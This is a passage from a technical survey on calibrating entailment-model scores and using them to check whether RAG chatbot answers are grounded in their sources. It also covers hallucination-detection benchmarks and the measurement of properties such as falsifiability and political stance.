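The formula assumes that only the base rate differs between the test set and the traffic. Harmful messages in the traffic must therefore resemble those in the test set, and so must harmless ones, which is rarely quite true. Test sets often include harmless messages that are hard to classify, while much real traffic is obviously harmless. When that is the case, a high score in the traffic is stronger evidence of harm than the table suggests. People trying to evade the filter have the opposite effect, because fewer harmful messages then get high scores.

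You also need to know the new base rate. If a team labels 1,000 random messages and finds 10 harmful ones, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected value of a 0.9 score could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.14.

Entailment models have no information about the base rate of harm in a company's traffic. Their training data reflects how often crowdworkers were asked to write entailed sentences, which was a third of the time in SNLI. Typed decision models have a similar problem. Deußer and colleagues asked Jev many yes/no questions about each text, such as whether it expressed each of 28 emotions. Jev's average probability for "yes" was 0.209, but the correct answer was yes only 4.1% of the time. They point out that Jev answers each question separately, so it can't account for only one or two emotions usually applying.

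A strong enough scorer is less affected by the base rate. When Sharma and colleagues resampled their tickets so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the customers were angry, Jev's average probability of anger was 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. The text almost always made clear whether the customer was angry, so the base rate had little effect. The English version of Laya averaged 0.14, 0.26 and 0.36, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

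### Repairs and what they need

Most repairs need texts that someone has labelled for the property itself, which is exactly what zero-shot users were hoping to avoid.

**Temperature scaling**, which Laya and Kev already use, needs the fewest labelled texts because they only have to determine one number, the constant T that divides the logits. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, the three-way score for "grounded" in the earlier example rises from 0.21 to 0.30, because the score for neutral falls, and the neutral-dropped score falls from 0.85 to 0.70. But a neutral-dropped score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 whatever T is, so this method couldn't correct a model that scores nearly every comment above 0.5 for "threat".

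The best T also depends on the data. For BERT, Desai and Durrett found a best value of 0.99 on the commonsense dataset it had trained on and 3.61 on a harder version. Temperature scaling can also improve the average while making individual scores worse. *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021) used it on an over-confident inference model and got closer to the annotators' proportions overall, but the model was then not confident about any example, even the clear ones. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, the ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human proportions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

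**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b, to turn a score s into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The second number shifts every score up or down, so it can correct a model that outputs "yes" too often. **Isotonic regression** is more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases, but it needs more labelled data and can fit noise. Neither method improves how the texts are ranked, so a scorer that can't separate harmful from harmless messages still can't after calibration.

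Some calibration methods don't need labelled examples. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) uses one called contextual calibration on prompted language models. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer when the input has no content, then corrects for any imbalance. You could try the same with an entailment model by scoring an empty text. This may remove a constant bias towards one label, but it can't show what fraction of the texts that score 0.8 are harmful.

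**A fitted threshold** is often enough if the pipeline only has to output yes or no. Deußer and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. This raised Jev's F1 for finding unfair clauses in terms of service, pooled over eight kinds of clause, from 0.50 to 0.75. For the 28 emotions, the median threshold was 0.86, well above the usual 0.5. Fitting a threshold did not help with finding void clauses in German consumer contracts, where F1 stayed at 0.20. Jev's AUROC on that task was only 0.78, so the problem was how it ranked the clauses. Fitted thresholds can also fail to carry over to new data. An open model's F1 for detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's rules) fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.73.

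**Conformal methods** choose the threshold to guarantee a maximum error rate. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) used one to detect hallucinations, meaning chatbot answers that their source documents don't support. Suppose you have 599 known hallucinations and want to miss at most 5% of new ones. You score all 599 and set the threshold at the 30th lowest score. If a new hallucination is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of 600 places in the ranking, and 30 of those are below the threshold. So the chance of missing it is 30/600, or 5%.

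The guarantee does not limit false alarms. Sinha applied the method to bart-large-mnli's entailment scores on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinations written by ChatGPT. The method caught 94% of the hallucinations, close to the target of 95%, but it also flagged every faithful answer. The two groups' scores overlapped so much that only a very low threshold could catch enough hallucinations.

The guarantee also depends on which labels are used to set the threshold. *Conformal Predictor for Improving Zero-shot Text Classification Efficiency* (2022) uses a fast model to shorten the list of labels before a slower entailment model chooses from it. The threshold is set using the entailment model's own predictions, so the guarantee is that the short list will usually contain the label the entailment model would have picked from the full list. This is sensible for saving computation, but the label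 the entailment model picks may be wrong.

### HALT-RAG, a calibrated scorer that can abstain

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) combines several of these repairs in a hallucination detector. It splits the source and the generated text into windows of 320 tokens and scores the pairs with two models, one based on RoBERTa and one on DeBERTa. A small classifier, trained on labelled hallucinations, takes the maximum and average scores along with simple features such as length and word overlap. Isotonic regression or Platt scaling then turns the classifier's output into a probability.

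On HaluEval, the ECE was 0.011 for summaries, 0.005 for question answering and 0.013 for dialogue. F1 was 0.78, 0.98 and 0.74, respectively. Removing the entailment scores lowered F1 on summaries by 4.5 points, while removing the word-based features lowered it by 1.3.

The detector can also abstain when its confidence is low. Abstaining on the least confident tenth of cases raised precision from 0.71 to 0.80 on summaries and from 0.71 to 0.78 on dialogue, but lowered F1 on dialogue from 0.74 to 0.72. Someone still has to handle the abstentions, so this option is most useful where people can review a tenth of the output.

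The scores are probably less well calibrated than the reported figures suggest. Goswami and Kurra correctly made each raw prediction with a classifier that hadn't trained on that item, but they then seem to have fitted the final calibration to those predictions and measured the expected calibration error on the same ones. The reported precision, recall and accuracy also imply that half of the summaries contained hallucinations. If only 5% did, and nothing else changed, a score of 0.9 would mean a probability of hallucination of about 0.32.

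Sinha built a similar ensemble and set its threshold to catch 95% of hallucinations on HaluEval. At that threshold, the ensemble also flagged 57% of the faithful answers. This is much better than bart-large-mnli alone, which flagged all of them, but the rate would still be too high for most products.

HALT-RAG shows that entailment scores can help produce a calibrated probability. But the calibration comes from labelled hallucinations, so the result is no longer zero-shot.

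### Calibration on a proxy label

Calibration makes a score match the frequency of whatever the labels record. Suppose a company can't afford to have experts label messages for harm, so it uses user reports as labels. After Platt scaling, 80% of the messages that score 0.8 get reported. Rude messages score high because people report them. A convincing investment scam scores 0.02, which is calibrated because only 2% of such messages get reported before the victims lose their money. More data of the same kind would make the 0.02 more precise but no better as an estimate of harm.

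Good calibration doesn't rule out shortcuts. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five models on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-driven if the words that influenced it most were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On news topics, every model had an expected calibration error of about 0.01, yet 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcut-driven.

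Their definition of a shortcut is broad enough to include "awesome" for positive sentiment, although the word is also good evidence of that sentiment. Relying on shortcuts also doesn't always come with good calibration. On hate speech, the models relied on them about as much and had ECEs between 0.36 and 0.48. But the news result shows that a model can have a very low ECE while relying heavily on individual words. Those words predict the topic well in the test data, so the probabilities are accurate there, but the probabilities would become inaccurate if the same words started appearing in other kinds of story.

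## Grounding: whether a source supports a claim

Entailment models are better suited to checking grounding than to scoring the other properties people use them for, because checking grounding is almost exactly the task they were trained on. The source document is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, so users don't have to write a template or rely on the model to understand an abstract word like "harmful". The main application is checking chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they look up documents and answer from them.

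### Support, truth and text without a source

Being supported by a source is different from being true. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) counts a text as consistent with its source if all its factual information agrees with the source, whether or not the source is correct. In one of its examples, a news story reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly has died aged 92, but the summary gives her age as 87, so the summary is ungrounded. If the story had printed 87 by mistake, the same summary would be grounded and false. A claim can also be true and ungrounded, as when a chatbot adds a correct fact that its documents don't contain. A company that uses grounding as a stand-in for truth is therefore assuming its documents are accurate.

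Scoring a chatbot's answer against the hypothesis "This text is grounded", the example used for the scoring formulas, is a much weaker test of grounding. The answer is the premise, and the model never receives the source. If two companies' chatbots give the same answer but only one company's documents support it, both answers get the same score. At most, the score can reflect whether the answer sounds like it is based on evidence.

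### From an answer to a score

Checking an answer against a source usually means splitting the answer into claims, pairing each claim with passages from the source, scoring every pair, and combining the scores. Suppose a chatbot writes "The clinic opened in 1998. It has 40 beds and treats children." The source has two passages. Passage 1 is "The clinic opened in 1998 and has 40 beds", and passage 2 is "Dr Osei runs the clinic's heart unit." The scores below are invented.

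| Claim | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 1998. | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| The clinic has 40 beds. | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| The clinic treats children. | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

SummaC, the early method that averages each sentence's best score, would give this answer 0.66, which passes a threshold of 0.5. Sinha also uses the best passage for each sentence but keeps only the lowest score, which is 0.06. Using the lowest score catches the invented claim here, but that score tends to fall as answers get longer.

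Splitting involves judgement too. "It has 40 beds" means little on its own, so whoever splits the answer has to replace "it" with "the clinic". Separating the claim about beds from the claim about children shows a reviewer which half of the sentence is wrong. Some sentences make no checkable claim. In *TRUE*, one chatbot begins a reply with "I've never heard of stamps", which no source could support. Honovich and colleagues found that personal remarks like this caused false alarms in 10 of the 62 dialogue responses they analysed.

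The choice of formula matters more for grounding than for most properties. The source doesn't mention whether the clinic treats children, so the correct class for that claim is neutral, as it is for most invented details. The three-way score counts neutral against the claim, as it should, but the neutral-dropped score leaves neutral out.

### SummaC and TRUE

Honovich and colleagues compared 12 automatic measures on 11 human-labelled datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, factual claims and paraphrases. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model had an average AUROC of 0.815, and SummaC had 0.814. A third method, which generates questions from the text being checked and tests whether the source leads to the same answers, reached 0.807. No other measure exceeded 0.722. These averages exclude two datasets because SummaC's model had trained on material from them. Averaging the scores of the three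 best methods raised the AUROC to 0.860, so their errors only partly overlap.

These results are much better than those of entailment models on threats or phishing, and they came without any training on most of the datasets. But on some of the datasets, a method could score well without judging whether the source supported the claim. On one set of chatbot replies, counting the words each reply shared with its source scored 0.864, higher than the entailment model's 0.826, because the ungrounded replies shared far fewer words with their sources.

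All three methods did worse on sources longer than about 200 words. This includes SummaC, which compares single sentences to avoid this problem. The methods also missed small errors in texts that were otherwise correct. For example, one source explains that "philately" is the English version of a French word, but the chatbot calls it "actually a french word".

Errors in the human labels limit what anyone can conclude from such comparisons. Honovich and colleagues reread 80 examples that all three methods had got wrong and judged that 35 were mislabelled. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 were mislabelled. A perfect checker would therefore appear to be wrong on about a tenth of the data.

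### Specialised checkers and LLM-AggreFact

For MiniCheck (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett kept the entailment format but fine-tuned small models on synthetic pairs of documents and claims instead of general inference data. The models matched GPT-4 at fact-checking. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that MiniCheck averages a macro F1 of 0.81 across six fact-checking datasets, with scores ranging from 0.73 on answers to specialists' questions to 0.91 on steps in chains of reasoning.

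The MiniCheck paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests whether models can judge if evidence documents support a statement. It now has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, uses balanced accuracy (mean recall), which here is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected.

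*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that typed decision models held the top five places on November 15, 2026, with averages between 78.5% and 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines two decision models with a general language model, also scored 79.5%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the order of the leading systems means little. Scores differ far more between datasets, with the leaders scoring about 60% on the specialists' questions and 87% to 91% on claims from RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot errors.

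Small encoders can still compete on particular kinds of text. On summaries of full-length news articles, a DeBERTa model called FactCG scored 70.1%, while the six systems with the best overall averages scored between 63.9% and 67.8%. But that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Hobbs and Hinson's results also allow a comparison between checking a summary in parts and judging it whole. On the same news summaries, GauntletScore, which checks the parts of each summary separately, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones. One of its decision models, judging each summary whole, caught 21. The full system got 15 summaries right that the single model got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time. But the general language model did nearly as well without splitting (75.0% against 77.1% on a sample), so the stronger model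 may account for much of the gain.

The system accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for the single decision model. It rejected fair paraphrases and claims with a trivial detail missing from the source. The more parts a claim has, the more likely a strict checker is to find one that the source doesn't quite cover.

Balanced accuracy can also fail to reflect what a reviewer would experience. RAGTruth contributes 15,102 supported claims to the benchmark but only 1,269 unsupported ones. The last column below is based on these counts.

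| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision model | 92.7% | 78.9% | 85.8% | 48% |
| GauntletScore | 84.9% | 90.8% | 87.8% | 34% |

GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy. It catches about 150 more unsupported claims than the single model, but wrongly flags nearly 1,200 more supported ones. The extra false alarms may be worth it for medical documents but not for a customer-service chatbot.

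### Errors that models make unprompted

RAGTruth contains about 18,000 language model responses in which annotators marked the unsupported words, according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The models were answering questions from web passages, describing businesses from structured data, or summarising news. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists four types of error: evident conflicts with the source, subtle conflicts, evident baseless additions, and subtle baseless additions. The responses come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so newer models may make different mistakes.

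The model card for *attest-grounding-large*, by its developer Metry63, compares entailment models before and after fine-tuning on 500 RAGTruth responses. The last column is calculated from the card's other figures, which imply that about 37% of the responses contained an unsupported claim.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Faithful responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, untuned, 0.18 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 | nearly 60% |
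| DeBERTa, untuned, 0.4 billion | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.64 | nearly 60% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned, 0.4 billion | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 | about 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.76 | about 31% |

The untuned models catch most errors mainly by flagging most responses. Flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.54, so 0.63 is only a modest improvement. Doubling the size of the model barely helped. Fine-tuning on about 112,000 labelled sentences from RAGTruth did help. The training labels used all three entailment classes, with sentences that plainly conflicted with the source labelled as contradictions and baseless additions labelled as neutral.

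Prompted language models can also have low precision, as entailment models do. On RAGTruth's question-answering part, prompted GPT-4-turbo had a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.91, according to *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Across all of RAGTruth, *LettuceDetect* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.63 for the same model and 0.79 for a small encoder fine-tuned to find unsupported words. Fine-tuning on labelled errors from the same benchmark seems to have helped more than using a larger model, at least compared with the prompted models of that time.

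Artificial errors are a poor substitute for natural ones. In HaluEval, ChatGPT was told to write wrong answers, whereas RAGTruth's errors are natural. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model as a detector and got an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's question answering but only 0.67 on RAGTruth's. Detectors that read another model's internal activations showed a similar gap in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), with an AUROC of nearly 1 on HaluEval and at most 0.84 on RAGTruth.

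This seems to conflict with Sinha's finding that bart-large-mnli had to flag every faithful answer in HaluEval to catch 94% of the false ones. The difference is probably because answers written to be wrong have a recognisable style, which a detector trained on HaluEval can learn, whereas an untuned entailment model can only compare the answer with the source. HALT-RAG's F1 of 0.98 on HaluEval's questions is therefore weak evidence that it would catch unintentional errors.

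Sinha also tested artificial errors made by swapping answers between questions, which mostly tests whether a scorer can detect a change of subject. A score that combined entailment with text similarity caught 96% of these errors and flagged no faithful answers. On RAGTruth, a threshold that caught about the same share of errors flagged 88% of the faithful answers.

SelfCheckGPT also uses entailment models. It asks a chatbot the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. This measures consistency rather than grounding, because the source is never the premise. Chen and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT had a precision of only 0.21 and a recall of 0.94 on RAGTruth's questions.

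### Whether the scores respond to support

A checker can do well on these benchmarks by relying on clues that merely accompany support, such as words shared by the source and the claim. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested this in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* for six measures: four specialised models (a version of SummaC, MiniCheck, AlignScore and UniEval), GPT-4o-mini with a prompt, and QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers.

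They first trained a small classifier that used only surface features, not meaning: how many word pairs and names the summary shared with the source, how similar their sentences were in a language model's numerical representation, how many of the summary's words didn't appear in the source, and how much shorter the summary was. A summary counted as easy if the classifier judged it correctly and confidently, hard if the classifier was confidently wrong, and medium if the classifier was uncertain.

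All six measures did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC dropped sharply on the others, while the specialised models and GPT-4o-mini held up better on the medium ones but struggled on the hard ones. This suggests that every measure benefits from surface clues, but the results probably exaggerate how much, because the hard summaries are by construction those where the clues are misleading. Summaries with wrong human labels will also tend to end up in the hard group, and Honovich and colleagues found many such labels among the examples that good checkers got wrong.

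The editing experiments avoid this problem because they compare versions of the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known errors, along with versions that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the summaries in ways that should not change the facts, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering sentences. A good measure should rise after the correction and barely change after GPT-4's rewrites.

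Correcting the errors in a summary did not meaningfully raise its QuestEval or SummaC score. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite introduced a negation but kept the meaning. Adding an irrelevant sentence copied from the source raised a faulty summary's score on most measures, often by as much as correcting the error did. If a measure averages over sentences, the copied sentence raises the average because the source supports it, even though the false sentence is still there.

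Ramprasad and Wallace then added short stock phrases with no factual content to the summaries. The phrases raised the scores of SummaC and the three specialised models by about 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. A phrase with no summary at all scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. The gains were often larger than the difference between summaries by strong and weak language models, so a leaderboard based on these measures could reward padding over accuracy.

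This failure is worse than the one where a text gets credit for describing itself as well sourced. An ideal entailment model would have to accept that self-description because it was part of the premise, but here the added phrase is part of the hypothesis. A source can't support "A and B" unless it supports A, so adding B should never make the claim more probable. Anyone can test a checker for this without labelled data by adding neutral sentences to answers and counting how often the score goes up. Scoring each sentence separately and keeping the lowest score prevents added sentences from raising the result.

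GPT-4o-mini did much better. It consistently scored the corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed little after harmless rewrites or added phrases. But it also relied partly on facts learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles with altered facts and two claims to score, one that matched the altered article and one that was true in the real world but unsupported by the article. It scored the unsupported claim higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported claims also narrowed.

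An error rate of 3% is still low, and far below the false-alarm rates of untuned entailment models. But the errors occur where grounding checks are most useful, when the document differs from what the model learned in training, as with changed prices, new policies, and fiction. GPT-4 may also have introduced a few errors into the study's supposedly harmless rewrites, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

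### Claims that need their question

An answer often can't be judged without the question. No one can tell what "Yes, within 30 days" claims without knowing what the customer asked. Even when the answer is a complete sentence, whether a source supports it can depend on the question. Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, give the premise "Jack is working in the park" and the hypothesis "Jack is sleeping in the park." Ordinary inference treats these as contradictory. But if the question is "Where is Jack?", the premise supports the hypothesis, because both sentences put him in the park.

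Canby and colleagues converted four datasets into this form and tested five GPT and Gemini models with and without the question. The table shows average balanced accuracy when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Material | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies checked against Wikipedia | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Stories built from photo captions | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Documents that may disagree | 0.65 | 0.58 |
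| RAGTruth answers | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Some of these drops result from how the data is structured. Each pair of biographies comes with an average of about 28 questions, some with supported answers and some without, so no single verdict on the pair could be right for all of them. The drop for RAGTruth is smaller because a chatbot's answer usually repeats enough of the question to make sense alone. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers checked small samples by hand, they agreed with between 76% and 94% of the labels.

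They tested only prompted language models, and an ordinary entailment model has no separate input for a question. The simplest solution is to rewrite the question and answer as one statement before scoring. For example, "Where is Jack?" and "In the park" become "Jack is in the park". This also removes the irrelevant detail about sleeping, but the person or language model doing the rewriting can introduce errors.

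### Support spread over several passages

Taking the best-matching passage works only if one passage contains all the support. Suppose a medical paper contains the sentences "Forty patients took the drug" and "Half of those who took it recovered." Together they support the claim that 20 patients recovered after taking the drug, but neither does alone. A correct entailment model should therefore label each sentence "neutral" with respect to the claim, and no rule for combining those two labels can recover the support. Joining the sentences into one premise solves this, but long premises are less like the training data and may exceed the model's input limit.

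*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared the two approaches on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. It retrieved the five most relevant sentences from each claim's source. A DeBERTa entailment model scored the sentences one at a time, while three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read all five together. DeBERTa's macro F1 was 0.32, and the language models' ranged from 0.64 to 0.79.

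Most of this gap probably comes from the rule for combining the scores, which dropped neutral and compared only the weighted totals for entailment and contradiction. As a result, the system hardly ever answered "not enough evidence". It gave the wrong label to 978 of the 1,025 claims for which that was the correct answer. In 61.5% of those errors, the model had put more than 90% of its weighted probability on neutral. For one claim, it had put 97% on neutral, but the system answered "support" because entailment made up 0.551 of the remainder, above the threshold of 0.52.

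Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had chosen the rule and its threshold using only supported or contradicted claims, and they counted every "not enough evidence" answer as an error, which favours a system that never abstains. On the 448 test claims with those two labels, DeBERTa was right 74% of the time, about the same as the language models at 70% to 78%. The experiment therefore shows how badly a threshold can fail when it is chosen without claims that lack enough evidence, but not how much scoring sentences separately reduces accuracy.

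They also tried accepting a verdict only when DeBERTa and a language model agreed, and treating every disagreement as "not enough evidence". This lowered the macro F1 of the best language model, Qwen3, from 0.79 to 0.74, because the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones. However, on the 31% of claims where the two models agreed, their verdict was right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen3 on all claims. A pipeline could accept those verdicts automatically and send the disagreements to human reviewers.

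## Falsifiability and other properties defined by a theory

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong. Falsifiability is useful to look for in a chatbot's answers because an answer that no evidence could count against gives the reader little to act on. Like grounding, falsifiability relates a claim to something else. A grounding check gives the model both the claim and its source, but a falsifiability check needs the observations the claim rules out, which are usually not in the text.

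### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in the 1930s as a way to separate scientific claims from others. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper divides all possible reports of observations into those consistent with a theory and those that contradict it. The theory is falsifiable if at least one possible report contradicts it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a report of a black swan at a particular place and time would contradict it. That claim is false, but a true claim can also be falsifiable, even though nobody will ever observe anything that contradicts it.

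Small changes in wording can make a claim unfalsifiable. "There is a black swan in this pond today" is falsifiable because someone can search the pond, but no finite search could rule out "There is a black swan somewhere."

The text alone doesn't always show whether a claim is falsifiable. If someone defends "all swans are white" by insisting that a black bird can't be a real swan, they have turned the claim into a definition, which no bird can refute. A claim about probability, such as "this drug halves the risk of a stroke", doesn't strictly rule out any particular set of results, so researchers have to decide in advance which results will count against it. Anyone labelling texts for falsifiability therefore needs a rule for such cases.

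### Three test sentences

A text can be falsifiable without mentioning testing or being wrong. The table uses invented scores to show how a scorer that tracks falsifiability would differ from one that relies on vocabulary.

| Text | Falsifiable? | Valid scorer | Scorer led by vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All swans are white." | Yes | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| "Our theory can be tested and could be proved wrong." | No, it names no theory and no observation | 0.10 | 0.95 |
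| "Everything happens for a reason." | No, any event is compatible with it | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The scorer that relies on vocabulary ranks the only falsifiable claim last. A better entailment model might well do the same, because texts get higher entailment scores when they assert a property.

Rewording the hypothesis as "This claim could turn out to be false" may make things worse. If all swans are white, the claim won't turn out to be false, so a model that treats the premise as true may choose "contradiction" even though the claim is falsifiable.

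### The nearest evidence

A short literature search in late 2026 found no study that validates an entailment model as a measure of falsifiability or testability, so a pipeline that uses such a score relies on an untested assumption. Its developers shouldn't use the scores to block or approve text, or to conclude that one chatbot makes more falsifiable claims than another, until they have compared the scores with labelled claims.

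The closest work uses a general language model as the judge. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, gave four language models 200 groups of related research papers and had each model propose one experiment per group. Every proposal had to state which result would support its hypothesis and which would falsify it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the proposals in pairs. The falsifying result didn't have to be a number, as long as the measurement, the comparison and the contradictory observation were clear.

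To check that their judge, Gemini, responded to falsifiability, Wang and colleagues took 20 proposals and damaged only the falsifiability of each. When the damage was obvious, Gemini chose the intact version in all 40 comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders. Its falsifiability score for the damaged version fell by almost two points on a scale from 0 to 4. With subtler damage, the score fell by less than one point, but Gemini still tended to choose the intact version. When rewrites changed only the style, every comparison was a tie.

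Among undamaged proposals, Gemini rated one as more falsifiable than the other in only 33 of 180 judgments. Three computer science students judged a sample of the proposals, and their falsifiability scores didn't separate the winners from the losers either. These results are encouraging for a strong language model that receives an explicit falsifying result. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary text, where writers rarely explain what would refute their claims, and they don't cover entailment models.

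A related property is the specificity of companies' climate commitments. *Climate-Eval* (2025) defines a commitment as specific if it contains "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". *Climate-NLI* (Yudanto, Sari and Zaki, 2024) tested the entailment model bart-large-mnli on 320 passages labelled for specificity and reported a macro F1 of 0.42. Tossing a coin would give close to 0.5 unless one class were very rare.

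The wording may explain much of this failure. The template added the label after "The text is climate change", which doesn't produce a grammatical sentence. The same model scored only 0.46 on whether a passage was about climate at all, a much easier question that also had an awkward hypothesis.

Yudanto and colleagues also trained a smaller entailment model on labelled climate texts, including 1,000 passages labelled for specificity. It scored 0.75, compared with 0.79 for an ordinary classifier trained only on the specificity labels. So a model can learn to judge specificity in the entailment format, but it needs labelled examples.

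Specificity also differs from falsifiability. "All swans are white" is falsifiable even though it contains no details, and a story full of names, dates and sums of money can be unfalsifiable if it includes an excuse for any missing evidence.

### Conspiracy theories

Many conspiracy theories include an excuse of this kind, since believers can treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up. If entailment models could detect conspiracy theories, that might be indirect evidence that they can detect unfalsifiable claims.

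*YouNICon* (Liaw, Huang and colleagues, 2023) collected videos from YouTube channels known for conspiracy theories. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of 3,161 videos contained a conspiracy theory, based on its title, description, tags and the start of its transcript. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.41.

Liaw and colleagues then gave three entailment models the hypothesis "That is a conspiracy" and dropped the neutral class. About 20% of the test videos contained a conspiracy theory, so flagging every video would give an F1 of 0.33 for the conspiracy class. The table compares this baseline with the models' results.

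| Method | F1 for conspiracy videos |
|---|---|
| Flag every video | 0.33 |
| Three entailment models, zero-shot | 0.34, 0.52 and 0.53 |
| Best entailment model after training on 64 videos | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, trained on the labelled videos | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the labelled videos | 0.68 |

Two of the zero-shot models clearly detected something related to conspiracy theories, but it may mostly have been the subject of the videos. RoBERTa scored 0.58 when Liaw and colleagues trained it on titles alone. A title can show that a video is about the moon landing, but it rarely shows how the video's maker deals with contrary evidence.

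Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a model could detect unfalsifiable claims, because the definitions that Liaw and colleagues cite are about secret plots by powerful people. Claims about such plots can be falsifiable, and some are true.

### Political stance

Entailment models do better on political stance, but only if they are large enough. In Burnham's test on support for Donald Trump, the Matthews correlation was 0.15 for DeBERTa-v3 small, 0.40 for base and 0.65 for large. GPT-4 reached 0.78 to 0.80 with its better prompts, at a much higher cost.

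The definition of stance probably explains much of this success. Burnham counts a text as expressing a stance if a human reader would infer from it that the author supports a proposition. This is almost the definition of textual entailment, so the entailment score measures something unusually close to stance. The definition also separates stance from sentiment. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" is cheerful but expresses opposition to Trump, and a model can identify that stance from what the sentence implies.

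The entailment model's performance dropped more than that of the trained classifier or the generative model on texts that didn't mention Trump by name. Burnham recommends other methods when understanding a text requires outside knowledge. For example, "come and take it" expresses support for gun ownership among American conservatives, but nobody could infer this from the words alone. Burnham also recommends other methods when researchers have a specific definition of a concept such as "hate" in mind. Falsifiability in Popper's sense has a specific definition, so this advice applies to it.

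These results don't show that entailment models can measure ideology. Burnham's definition of stance excludes guessing someone's party from texts about other subjects. The study of COVID-19 tweets measured each user's ideology from their Twitter network and used the entailment model only to classify what the tweets said about the pandemic.

### Psychological questionnaires as entailment prompts

Anxiety and depression are also theoretical constructs, which psychologists measure with standard questionnaires. In *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) turned three questionnaires into 1,408 pairs of premises and hypotheses. The third questionnaire measures sense of coherence, the feeling that life is understandable, manageable and meaningful. One pair has the premise "People whom I counted on failed me" and the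 hypothesis "It always happened to me." A high entailment score from a model on this pair counts as a pessimistic answer.

In this study, the entailment model takes the place of the person answering the questionnaire. Reuben and colleagues compared 88 models on the same text, whereas a text scorer uses one model to compare many texts. They made the pairs ambiguous so that the models' outputs would differ. Their results therefore don't show that an entailment model can detect anxiety in someone's writing.

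The study is still a useful example of how to validate a theoretical construct. Reuben and colleagues first checked whether the questions in each questionnaire gave consistent results, and found values of Cronbach's alpha between 0.71 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect consistency. They then checked the relationships that psychological theory predicts. Across the 88 models, anxiety and depression correlated at 0.77 with each other and at −0.75 and −0.85 with sense of coherence, which matches the pattern in humans. Finally, they trained seven models further on depressive sentences. As expected, anxiety and depression scores rose, and sense of coherence fell.

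However, a general tendency to treat bad events as frequent could produce all of these results. To test this, Reuben and colleagues also trained the seven models on hate speech, which is negative without being depressive, and found no statistically significant change. With so few models, this is only weak evidence against the general tendency. Average sense of coherence still fell by 0.65 after the hate speech, compared with 0.81 after the depressive sentences.

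Training on MultiNLI also lowered the anxiety and depression scores. The training that lets a model answer the questionnaire therefore changes its answers.

### Moral values and grain calibration

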